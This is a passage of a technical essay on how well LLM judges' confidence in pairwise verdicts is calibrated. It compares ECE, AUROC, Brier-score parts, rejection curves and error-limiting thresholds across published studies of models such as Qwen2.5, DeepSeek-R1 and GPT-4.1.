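Training is perhaps the most plausible explanation. Google fine-tuned Flan-T5 on tasks with fixed target answers. Alibaba did the same kind of fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-Instruct but followed it with training on preferences between answers. The two kinds of training can reward different levels of confidence. Imagine a group of comparisons that a model can't tell apart, in which A is right 70% of the time. Training on target answers normally minimises the log loss. Like the Brier score used to train the linear probe, it is lowest when the model's probability *p*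 of choosing A is 0.7, the calibrated value. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right choice and 0 for each wrong one, the average reward is

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

This is highest at *p* = 1, so the model does best by always choosing A. Like the second case, preference training rewards better answers regardless of the model's probabilities. But it usually also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, and it mostly applies to whole answers rather than a choice between two labels. The calculation shows how preference training could cause overconfidence, but it doesn't establish that this happened in Qwen2.5.

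Skywork-Critic had further training on comparisons and was still less overconfident than Qwen2.5. But Badshah and colleagues didn't test the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 that it was built from, so the effect of that training is unclear.

A more direct test would compare Qwen2.5-Instruct with the pretrained Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Alibaba has released the weights of both, and a tester could give them the same pairs, the same plain-text prompt and the same opening words for the answer. Since the architecture and prompt would be identical, any difference in calibration would come from the training after pretraining. Testing the model after each stage of that training would show whether the preference stage was responsible, but that would require the intermediate versions.

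## Calibration of larger and reasoning judges

The Qwen2.5 judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and several models that reason at length before answering. Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges, all of which write out their reasoning. The best of these judges had much lower calibration errors than Qwen2.5-Instruct had on JudgeBench, mostly because they were right more often.

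### Fourteen judges on 350 pairs

Tian and colleagues gave each judge all 350 pairs. They measured confidence using the judge's stated confidence, agreement among ten runs and, for eight of the models, token probabilities. The accuracies below come from the runs with stated confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, verbalised | ECE, agreement | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 13.0% | – |
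| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0% | 18.5% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% | 27.3% | 18.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 34.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 31.0% | 15.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 36.2% | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
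| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5% | 14.4% | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 64.6% |

A perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 4% by chance on 350 pairs, so this test can't distinguish Qwen3-235B from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the other differences are too large to be due to chance.

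The judges' stated confidence barely varied with their accuracy. A judge's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum is between 88 and 91% for eight of the 14 judges, even though their accuracy ranges from 42.0% for Llama-3.3-70B to 77.4% for Qwen3-235B. If these eight were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 89%, and their ECEs differed almost entirely because their accuracy did.

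### How a two-way choice can score 20%

Guessing between two answers should give an accuracy of about 50%. With 350 pairs, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so Mistral-Nemo's 20.3% is 11 standard errors below chance. A judge can do worse than guessing if the wrong answers are persuasive, but it seems unlikely that this explains errors on four pairs out of five.

Tian and colleagues don't say how they scored a judge that changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *JudgeBench*, ran each judge twice on every pair, once in each order. They counted the judge as right only if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. They counted two ties, or a verdict that flipped with the order, as wrong.

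Under this rule, a judge that tosses a coin for each verdict scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%. With a simple prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model picked the first answer in 624 of 700 runs and scored 7.4%.

Tian and colleagues probably inherited the rule. Their prompt opens with the same wording as that simple prompt, and GPT-4o's accuracy in their token-probability test was 50.86% (178 of 350 pairs), exactly what Tan and colleagues report for GPT-4o with the simple prompt. If Tian and colleagues had shown each pair in only one order, accuracy should have been higher, because flipped verdicts would have been right half the time.

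Unreadable replies may also have lowered some accuracies. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned judge, a version of Prometheus 2, gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 runs. Tian and colleagues require replies in JSON, a structured text format, but don't report how many replies failed. Failures could explain the odd result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average stated confidence was at most 70%, while the upper limit for every other judge was at least 82%. If the scoring program recorded each failed reply as a wrong verdict with zero confidence, failures would lower both accuracy and average confidence.

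### What the two-order rule does to ECE

If Tian and colleagues did use the two-order rule, their confidence and accuracy figures describe different events. A judge's stated confidence of 80% refers to the verdict it has just given. The two-order rule counts the judge as correct only if it is also right with the answers swapped, which is harder.

The size of the effect depends on how often the judge flips. If it flips on a share *f* of the pairs, it is right in exactly one of the two orders on each of them. With no ties or unreadable replies, this gives:

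accuracy in both orders = accuracy in a single order − *f*/2

Suppose a judge is 80% confident in every verdict and right in 80% of single presentations, so it is perfectly calibrated. If swapping the order of the two responses changes its verdict on 20% of pairs, its accuracy under the two-order rule is 70%, and its ECE is 10%.

The same formula gives rough corrections for Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4o, though both would still be badly overconfident. If Mistral-Nemo was guessing, with a single-order accuracy of 50%, it must have flipped on about 59% of pairs. That is plausible, since Tan and colleagues found that JudgeLM-7B, another small judge, flipped on 60%. Mistral-Nemo's ECE would then be about 45% instead of 74%, assuming it was overconfident at every level. For GPT-4o, a flip rate of 20% would raise accuracy from 50 to 60% and lower the verbalised ECE from 39 to 29%.

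Flip rates also vary between judges, from 18 to 60% among the fine-tuned judges that Tan and colleagues tested. The rule therefore adds more to the ECE of some judges than others, which could change their ranking. The rule makes sense for measuring accuracy, because a judge that flips can't reliably tell the two answers apart. But a calibration test that uses it should define confidence as the judge's probability of being right in both orders.

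### What reasoning changes

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a useful comparison because both have 671 billion parameters and DeepSeek built them from the same base model, but only R1 reasons before it replies. Tian and colleagues' prompt puts the verdict and the confidence before the explanation, so V3 had to give its verdict before writing anything about the pair.

R1's verbalised ECE was 12.1%, compared with 36.2% for V3, but R1 doesn't seem to have expressed more doubt. Its average confidence was at most 89%, and V3's was at most 86%. R1 was better calibrated because it was right in 77% of the pairs, compared with 50% for V3.

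R1 does appear less certain on the other two measures. With agreement confidence, the upper limit was 93% for R1 and 98% for V3. With token probabilities, it was 85% for R1 and 99% for V3. R1's 85% is surprising, because a judge that has already written out its reasoning should be almost certain which label to write. Tian and colleagues don't explain where in R1's output they read the probabilities.

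Repeated runs helped several reasoning judges but did little for most of the others. R1's accuracy rose from 76.9% in a single run to 85.4% with a vote across ten runs. For R1-Distill-Llama, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 71.7%, and using agreement confidence instead of verbalised confidence halved its ECE. Voting did not change the accuracy of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Their runs nearly always agreed, so agreement confidence was close to 100% and their ECE rose to about 35%. Agreement confidence did not improve calibration for every reasoning judge, as o3-mini and Qwen3-235B both had slightly higher ECEs with it.

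Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues at Google (2025) had a similar experience with reasoning judges. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B several times on each pair. They report that a judge's vote is nearly fixed once it has written its reasoning, so weighting votes by their probability adds little. When asked for a confidence figure, the judges almost always gave a high one. The researchers therefore used the vote counts, which distinguish a 9–0 result from a 5–4 one. They measured errors in the final decisions, not ECE, so their results don't show how well calibrated the vote shares were.

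Tian and colleagues' solution is to add another model, called a fuser, that reads the verdicts, confidence figures and explanations of several judges and gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4 to 86.3% and ECE fell from 11.8 to 6.4%. A majority vote among the judges reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8%. The results depend heavily on the choice of fuser. Two models were worse calibrated as fusers than on their own, with ECE rising from 12.1 to 21.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 39.3 to 44.1% for GPT-4o.

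### Eight judges that write out their reasoning

Radharapu and colleagues tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a J1 version of each, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict. The other two judges, Llama Scout (109 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

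The table gives ECE for verbalised confidence, agreement among ten runs and the linear probe on the judge's activations.

| Judge | Correctness: verbalised | Agreement | Probe | Preference: verbalised | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.4% | 15.4% | 7.5% | 16.6% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| J1 Llama 8B | 21.3% | 26.1% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama 70B | 13.1% | 20.2% | 2.5% | 12.1% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
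| J1 Llama 70B | 7.4% | 12.8% | 1.8% | 12.0% | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 10.8% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 10.5% | 10.9% | 3.9% | 19.5% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama Scout | 16.0% | 29.4% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 32.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.2% | 10.3% | 11.9% | 22.3% | 19.3% | 17.1% |

The probe had a lower ECE than verbalised confidence in all 16 cases and than agreement in 13. But Radharapu and colleagues had trained it on other comparisons from the same two sets, which gave it an advantage. On JudgeBench, which they didn't use for training, the probe still beat verbalised confidence for seven of the eight judges and tied with it for GPT-OSS-20B.

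Their JudgeBench results also show how much the test conditions matter. Radharapu and colleagues' Llama 70B judge had an accuracy of 64.4% and a verbalised ECE of 14.5%, while Tian and colleagues' Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 42.0% and a verbalised ECE of 47.4%. About 22 points of the 33-point difference in ECE correspond to the second judge's lower accuracy, and the other 11 to its higher upper limit on average confidence (89% against 79%).

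The two tests differed in several ways. Radharapu and colleagues asked for reasoning, told the judge to express any doubts, and used 620 pairs, which probably include 270 that Tan and colleagues generated with a different model. They don't mention running each pair in both orders, and none of their judges scored below 50%. Tan and colleagues also let the judge reason, and their Llama-3.1-70B scored 52.3% under the two-order rule, which suggests that the rule accounts for a good part of the accuracy gap.

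### Why probes did worse on RewardBench

On RewardBench, the probe had a higher ECE than verbalised confidence for all eight judges. The difference was largest for J1 Llama 8B, whose ECE was 19.0% with the probe and 0.7% with verbalised confidence.

Radharapu and colleagues' explanation is that RewardBench is easy. Judges state high confidence whatever the question, and on RewardBench they are right often enough to justify it. The results for J1 Llama 8B support this:

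| Comparisons | Accuracy | Verbalised ECE | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 54.9% | 26.3% | 81.2% |
| Human preference | 60.5% | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 0.7% | 85.1% |

Accuracy was almost 30 points higher on RewardBench than on JudgeBench, but the limit on average confidence was only 4 points higher. If the judge was overconfident throughout the two harder benchmarks, its average confidence stayed between about 79 and 85% on all three, which roughly matches its accuracy on RewardBench. A developer who tested the judge only on RewardBench would conclude that it was almost perfectly calibrated.

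The probe was instead underconfident. Radharapu and colleagues describe its estimates as conservative and argue that this is desirable where wrong verdicts are costly, as in medicine or law. The training data probably contributed to the underconfidence. J1 Llama 8B was right about 60% of the time on the datasets from which the probe's training examples were drawn. If the probe was underconfident throughout RewardBench, its average confidence there was about 65%, much closer to 60% than to the judge's actual RewardBench accuracy of 84.4%. The probe for Llama 70B was better calibrated, with an ECE of 6.7%.

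A comparison of training methods supports the same conclusion. When Radharapu and colleagues trained the Llama 70B probe with cross-entropy loss instead of the Brier score, its ECE fell from 12.0% to 6.5% on RewardBench but rose from 6.2% to 21.8% on JudgeBench, which is the harder benchmark.

### Fine-tuned judges

Fine-tuning improved accuracy more reliably than calibration. J1 Llama 8B was right in 84.4% of RewardBench comparisons, 10 percentage points more than the original Llama 8B. But J1's verbalised ECE was higher on both the correctness and the preference comparisons, and its agreement ECE on preferences more than doubled, from 14.3% to 31.0%.

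The clearest evidence comes from JudgeBench, where the two 8-billion-parameter judges had the same accuracy, 54.9%. Verbalised ECE was 18.8% for the original and 26.3% for the fine-tuned version, so fine-tuning made the judge more confident without making it more accurate.

The larger judges did better. J1 Llama 70B had a verbalised ECE of 7.4% on the correctness comparisons, compared with 13.1% for the original model. Much of the improvement came from mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 69% to 87%. But on JudgeBench, its ECE was 1 point higher than the original's. Fine-tuning Qwen 32B changed its accuracy and verbalised ECE by no more than about 2 points on most of the sets.

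### Bigger is not always better calibrated

In some of the results, larger judges were better calibrated. Verbalised ECE was 57.0% for GPT-4.1-nano, 32.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 26.4% for GPT-4.1. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests, verbalised ECE was 4 to 5 points lower for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B on the correctness, preference and JudgeBench comparisons.

With agreement confidence, the order of the two Llama models reverses. Llama 70B had an ECE of 20.2% on correctness and 22.3% on preferences, compared with 15.4% and 14.3% for Llama 8B, even though the larger model was more accurate. Its runs agreed more often, and its lead in agreement was larger than its lead in accuracy. On preferences, the limit on average agreement was about 88% for Llama 70B and 72% for Llama 8B, a gap of 16 points, compared with 8 points for accuracy.

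Larger judges are not always better calibrated across model families either. DeepSeek-V3 has almost three times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B but had three times the verbalised ECE. Llama Scout, the largest judge in Radharapu and colleagues' study, had the highest agreement ECE on both correctness and preference comparisons. When both models stated their confidence, Qwen 32B was better calibrated than Llama 70B on correctness but worse on preferences.

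Radharapu and colleagues found that when confidence was measured by agreement across repeated runs, the Llama judges were overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident. The Qwen result is puzzling because average agreement can't be lower than the average accuracy of single runs. On every pair, at least as many runs back the majority verdict as are right. J1 Qwen 32B was right in 94.3% of RewardBench comparisons in the verbalised test, yet its agreement ECE was 24.9%. If it was underconfident throughout, its average agreement was only about 70%.

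The difference between the families could come partly from the verdict format. The Qwen judges score each answer from 0 to 10 instead of naming a winner, so a run can end in equal scores or with a score that the program can't read. If such runs count towards the ten but favor neither answer, they lower the agreement figure. Radharapu and colleagues don't report how often such runs occurred.

### Results for models from 2026

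Pairwise calibration results for current models are scarce. The 2026 study by Badshah and colleagues used the older Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. Landesberg compared five judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a shared sample of 500 prompts, but reported the quality of their scores rather than their ECE.

Other 2026 studies use newer judges but do not measure calibration. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has GPT-5.2 compare answers from pairs of models and reports how often it errs, but not its confidence in each verdict. The study found that GPT-5.2 performed poorly when comparing Claude 4 with Qwen3-235B.

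The word "calibration" can also mislead, because papers use it in different senses. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), it means agreement with human experts, and the researchers chose GPT-5.4 as their judge partly because its wrong passes and wrong failures were nearly balanced. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) use it to mean adjusting the scores that GPT-5 and Kimi K3 give to single answers so that they match human scores.

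*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports ECE for newer models, but it tests model confidence in general, not pairwise judging. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 6.9% and an accuracy of 76.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 8.6% and an accuracy of 82.7%. These errors are well below most of those in Tian and colleagues' study, but the questions are different, so the lower errors don't show that the same models would be well calibrated as judges.

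Accuracy didn't determine calibration there either. Claude Opus 4.5, at 74.5% accuracy, was almost as accurate as Opus 4.6, but its ECE of 14.1% was twice as high. GPT-5 had similar ECEs at its low, standard and high settings (7.8, 6.7 and 7.6%), and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano had an ECE of 8.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an ECE of 34.4%.

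## What a low expected calibration error does not show

ECE doesn't measure whether a judge's correct verdicts get higher confidence than its wrong ones, which a user needs to know before sending only the low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer. A judge can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence scores don't help identify the wrong verdicts.

### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

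AUROC = P(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ × P(*c*_right = *c*_wrong)

Suppose a judge's right verdicts have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, and its wrong verdicts 0.85 and 0.60. The right verdict has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, so the AUROC is 0.67. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Below 0.5, wrong verdicts tend to have the higher confidence.

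For every possible confidence threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of right verdicts above it against the share of wrong verdicts above it. Only the order of the confidence figures affects AUROC. If the judge in the example ranked its verdicts in the same order but reported confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, its AUROC would still be 0.67, though its calibration would be quite different.

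Judge X, from the earlier example, is right in 750 of 1,000 comparisons and gives every verdict a confidence of 75%, so its ECE is zero. But its right and wrong verdicts all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores don't help a user find the 250 errors. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives this problem as its reason for using AUROC.

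In a small test, Judge X can even get a lower ECE than a calibrated judge that does discriminate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the average tends to give a lower measured error than reporting true, varied probabilities. This happens because chance error grows with the number of bins in use. On 350 pairs, a calibrated judge that spreads its verdicts over five bins has an expected ECE of about 4%. Judge X uses only one bin, so its expected ECE is 0.8 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 350) = 1.9%.

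### Low error without discrimination in real judges

Real judges can come close to this when they state their confidence in words. The table compares stated confidence with token probabilities for the same verdicts. The results for Qwen2.5 come from Badshah and colleagues, and those for OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo come from Jung and colleagues. AlpacaEval contains pairs of chatbot answers, and TL;DR contains pairs of summaries.

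| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, MT-Bench | 75.2% | Verbalised | 11.4% | 0.450 |
| | | Token probability | 23.4% | 0.704 |
| GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 72.4% | Verbalised | 21.5% | 0.550 |
| | | Token probability | 21.7% | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TL;DR | 76.0% | Verbalised | 19.4% | 0.548 |
| | | Token probability | 19.6% | 0.731 |

For Qwen2.5, a developer choosing by ECE would pick verbalised confidence, which has half the ECE of token probabilities but is useless for finding mistakes. Its AUROC of 0.450 is slightly worse than guessing, though the shortfall could be chance, since many MT-Bench pairs share a question and so are not independent. For GPT-4-turbo, the two methods have similar ECE, but token probabilities are much better at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

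The rest of Badshah and colleagues' main results show the same pattern. Across the 12 combinations of four judges and three benchmarks, verbalised confidence had an AUROC between 0.450 and 0.502, while token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.658 and 0.799. Yet verbalised confidence had the lower ECE in ten of the 12 combinations.

Skywork-Critic, the judge fine-tuned to compare answers, appears to be a real example of a judge with constant confidence. On all three benchmarks, its verbalised AUROC was 0.500 and its ECE equalled its accuracy minus 50 percentage points, to within rounding. On MT-Bench, for example, its accuracy was 77.1% and its ECE 27.1%. These figures fit a confidence of 0.5 for every verdict, perhaps a default that the program recorded when the judge gave no number. A default of 0.771 would have produced an ECE of zero on MT-Bench without adding any information about which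 verdicts were correct.

AUROC depends on the questions as well as the judge. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a token-probability AUROC of 0.739 on RewardBench but only 0.575 on the harder JudgeBench. Grimbly found a similar effect in models answering multiple-choice questions. Their AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages, but the gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions to match the accuracy in the African languages. An AUROC from one benchmark may overstate how well a judge can flag its mistakes on harder material.

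### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Radharapu and colleagues used to train their probe, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For a judge, it is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), so lower is better. In 1973 Murphy split it into three parts, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains:

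Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With acc for overall accuracy and the same bin notation as for ECE, the parts are:

- reliability = Σ (n_m/N) × (conf_m − acc_m)²
- resolution = Σ (n_m/N) × (acc_m − acc)²
- uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

Reliability is the calibration error with squared gaps, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The split into these three terms is exact when all the verdicts in each bin have the same confidence.

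Like Judge X, Judge Z is right in 75% of its comparisons. It gives half of its verdicts a confidence of 1.0 and is right in 95% of those. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.6 and is right in 55% of those.

| | Judge X | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.15 |
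| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Judge Z is worse calibrated than Judge X but more useful. In 1,000 comparisons, a reviewer who checks the 500 verdicts Judge Z is less confident in will find 225 of its 250 errors. A reviewer who checks 500 of Judge X's verdicts will find about 125 errors, because Judge X's confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose which verdicts to check.

The uncertainty part equals the Brier score of a judge that always states its own accuracy as its confidence, so it also serves as a benchmark. A judge with a higher Brier score would have done better to state that constant figure for every pair. By this standard, only two of the 14 judges that Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, gave useful verbalised confidence. GPT-4o, for example, was right in 49.7% of pairs, so always stating 49.7% would have given it a Brier score of 0.25, but its stated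 confidence scored 0.40. Tian and colleagues probably counted a verdict as right only if the judge was right in both orders, which may have made some of these results look worse.

The two judges that passed had almost equal accuracies and ECEs, but their Brier scores were 0.16 for Qwen3-235B and 0.13 for DeepSeek-R1, a difference that ECE does not reflect. DeepSeek-R1's lower score must come from better resolution, smaller squared calibration gaps or both, but the total Brier score is not enough to determine which.

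Tian and colleagues object to the Brier score for this reason. Reporting its three parts separately answers the objection. Dimitriadis and Gneiting (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend a similar split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The total Brier score can also mislead when accuracies differ. A judge that always gives 90% confidence on an easy benchmark and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than Judge Z's, although its confidence is as uninformative as Judge X's.

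### Accepting only confident verdicts

A more practical test is to accept only verdicts above a confidence threshold and count the errors among them. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, a threshold of 0.90 kept 90.7% of pairs, and 25.1% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. A calibrated judge would have gotten at most 10% wrong.

The threshold filtered out some doubtful verdicts, but not many. Since the judge was wrong in 26.9% of all pairs, about 45% of these rejected verdicts must have been wrong, which is close to guessing. But they contained only about 15% of the judge's errors, and a user would have accepted the other 85%.

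A judge can also pass this test because the questions are easy. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong in 9.4% of the verdicts it gave with at least 0.90 confidence. But it was wrong on only 13.4% of all pairs, so there were few errors for the threshold to remove.

#### The rejection curve

A rejection curve shows accuracy across all confidence thresholds instead of just one. The tester removes comparisons one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plots the accuracy of those that remain. If confidence separates correct judgments from incorrect ones, the curve rises. Judge X's curve stays flat at 75%, apart from random variation, while Judge Z's rises from 75% to 95% as the tester removes the less confident half.

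Fathullah and Gales plotted rejection curves for comparisons between SummEval summaries. Accuracy on the remaining comparisons rose as they removed the least confident ones, but it fell again once only the most confident were left. The same happened when they ranked comparisons by the estimated probability that two summaries were in the wrong order. A user who kept tightening the threshold would eventually discard verdicts that were more accurate, on average, than those kept.

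Fathullah and Gales describe this as overconfidence, but it is also a discrimination problem, because an overconfident judge would still have a rising curve if its accuracy always rose with its confidence. One possible cause is a single overrated summary, which can produce up to 30 confident errors.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives figures for a similar pattern. A panel of LLM votes predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The researchers measured agreement with the real results using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and accepted only predictions where one side led the vote by a given margin.

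| Required margin | Predictions accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.30 |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.27 |

The final drop could easily be chance, because the interval for unanimous votes runs from 0.01 to 0.52. But requiring unanimity instead of a margin of 0.6 halved the number of accepted predictions and brought no visible gain.

### Limiting errors without calibrated confidence

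A user who has some labelled comparisons can limit errors without calibrated confidence. The user can find the threshold that keeps errors to 10% on those comparisons, rather than assume that a threshold of 0.90 will do so. This method uses the confidence figures only to rank the comparisons.

The difficulty is that a threshold can look safe on the labelled pairs by luck. Jung and colleagues' *Trust or Escalate*, which came before SCOPE, allows for this with a confidence bound. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count the accepted labelled verdicts, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*, and calculate the highest true error rate *R* that satisfies

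P(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*

They stop lowering the threshold when this rate would exceed the user's limit. If errors become more common as the threshold falls, the final threshold meets the limit with probability at least 1 − *δ*. A cluster of errors among the most confident verdicts, like the one on Fathullah and Gales's curves, could stop the search almost immediately.

Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena with 500 labelled pairs and *δ* = 0.1, aiming for at least 85% agreement with human preferences. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data:

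| Method | Pairs accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold fitted without a bound | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chain of three models, threshold fitted with the bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Trusting the confidence figures almost never met the target, and fitting the threshold without allowing for chance met it about half the time. The full method met the target in 91% of splits, as designed, and used GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of the evaluations. It also tended to withhold verdicts on pairs that people disagreed about more. On average, 82% of human annotators chose the majority answer for the withheld pairs, compared with 90% for the accepted ones.

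#### SCOPE's rule and its guarantee

Badshah and colleagues' SCOPE has no such bound and instead subtracts one error from the number permitted on the labelled pairs. Their theorem requires the labelled and new comparisons to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. If they are, as with random samples from the same population, the theorem limits the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10%, however badly calibrated the judge is.

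The limit applies on average over possible sets of labelled pairs, so the error rate at a threshold chosen from one particular set may exceed it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen2.5-7B's error rate averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across splits. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is stricter because it restricts how often the error rate can exceed the limit. If a threshold accepts 100 labelled verdicts and the limit is 10%, SCOPE allows nine errors and Jung and colleagues' bound allows five.

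#### Coverage depends on discrimination

A guarantee lowers coverage, the share of comparisons on which the system gives a verdict. With a 10% limit, SCOPE's coverage for Qwen2.5-7B was 24.6% on MT-Bench and only 2.3% on JudgeBench. A user would still need another way to judge about three-quarters of the MT-Bench pairs.

On MT-Bench, the order-averaged probabilities that SCOPE uses were slightly worse calibrated for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than for the 7-billion version, but they discriminated much better:

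| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.8% | 14.3% | 0.685 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.6% | 17.4% | 0.777 | 50.4% |

The larger judge had twice the coverage despite its higher ECE. It was also 3 points more accurate, which helped, but that difference is small compared with the doubling of coverage. The contrast is starker between the constructed judges. With unlimited labelled data and a 10% limit, a fitted threshold would accept half of Judge Z's verdicts and none of Judge X's.

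Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence figures can't raise the share of questions a model can answer within a given error rate. Grimbly found that a model could answer 7.6% of African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate. Refitting the confidence figures with a logistic curve lowered the ECE but left that share unchanged. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls discrimination "the hard part" and calibration "the fixable part." Recalibration can also make discrimination worse. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* describes an overfitted correction that destroyed the ranking by giving different scores the same value.

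#### When the labelled pairs are wrong or different

The guarantee can fail if new comparisons are harder than the labelled ones. When Badshah and colleagues fitted the threshold on RewardBench and applied it to MT-Bench, the error rate was 15.7 to 19.3%, depending on the judge, instead of the permitted 10%. When they fitted it on MT-Bench and applied it to RewardBench, the error rate was 3.5 to 5.3%, so the system withheld many verdicts it could have given. Smaller changes may do less harm. Jung and colleagues' method still met its target in over 90% of splits when the labelled and new pairs contained answers from different models.

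Wrong labels mainly reduce coverage. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random before fitting the threshold, coverage for Qwen2.5-32B on MT-Bench fell from 51% to 5%, while the error rate against the original labels stayed below the limit. Human preference labels often contain this much disagreement, so a strict error limit may be impractical even with a good judge.

The number of labelled pairs matters less. Coverage for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench was 23.4% with 200 pairs, almost as high as with 1,000. With 50 pairs it was 18.9%, and the average error rate stayed below 10%.

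### TH-Score

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE overlooks the high-confidence verdicts that users act on. They propose the TH-Score, which considers only verdicts with a confidence within a margin *ε* of 0 or 100%, normally 10 points:

TH-Score = (exp(*a* − 0.5) − 1) × *s*

Here *a* is the accuracy of those verdicts and *s* is the percentage of all comparisons they represent. The score is positive when accuracy is above 50%, and it rises with both accuracy and coverage. It supplements ECE by taking into account the number of these verdicts, so a judge can't score well by being right at high confidence in only a handful of cases.

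GPT-4.1's accuracy fell as the margin widened to cover more pairs. With a margin of 5 points, all four of its verdicts in the range were right, but they made up only 1.1% of the 350 pairs. With a margin of 10 points, accuracy was 83.5% on 38.0% of pairs, and with 15 points it was 69.2% on 74.3%. These figures are more informative than the score that combines them, because a user can see both accuracy and coverage at each margin.

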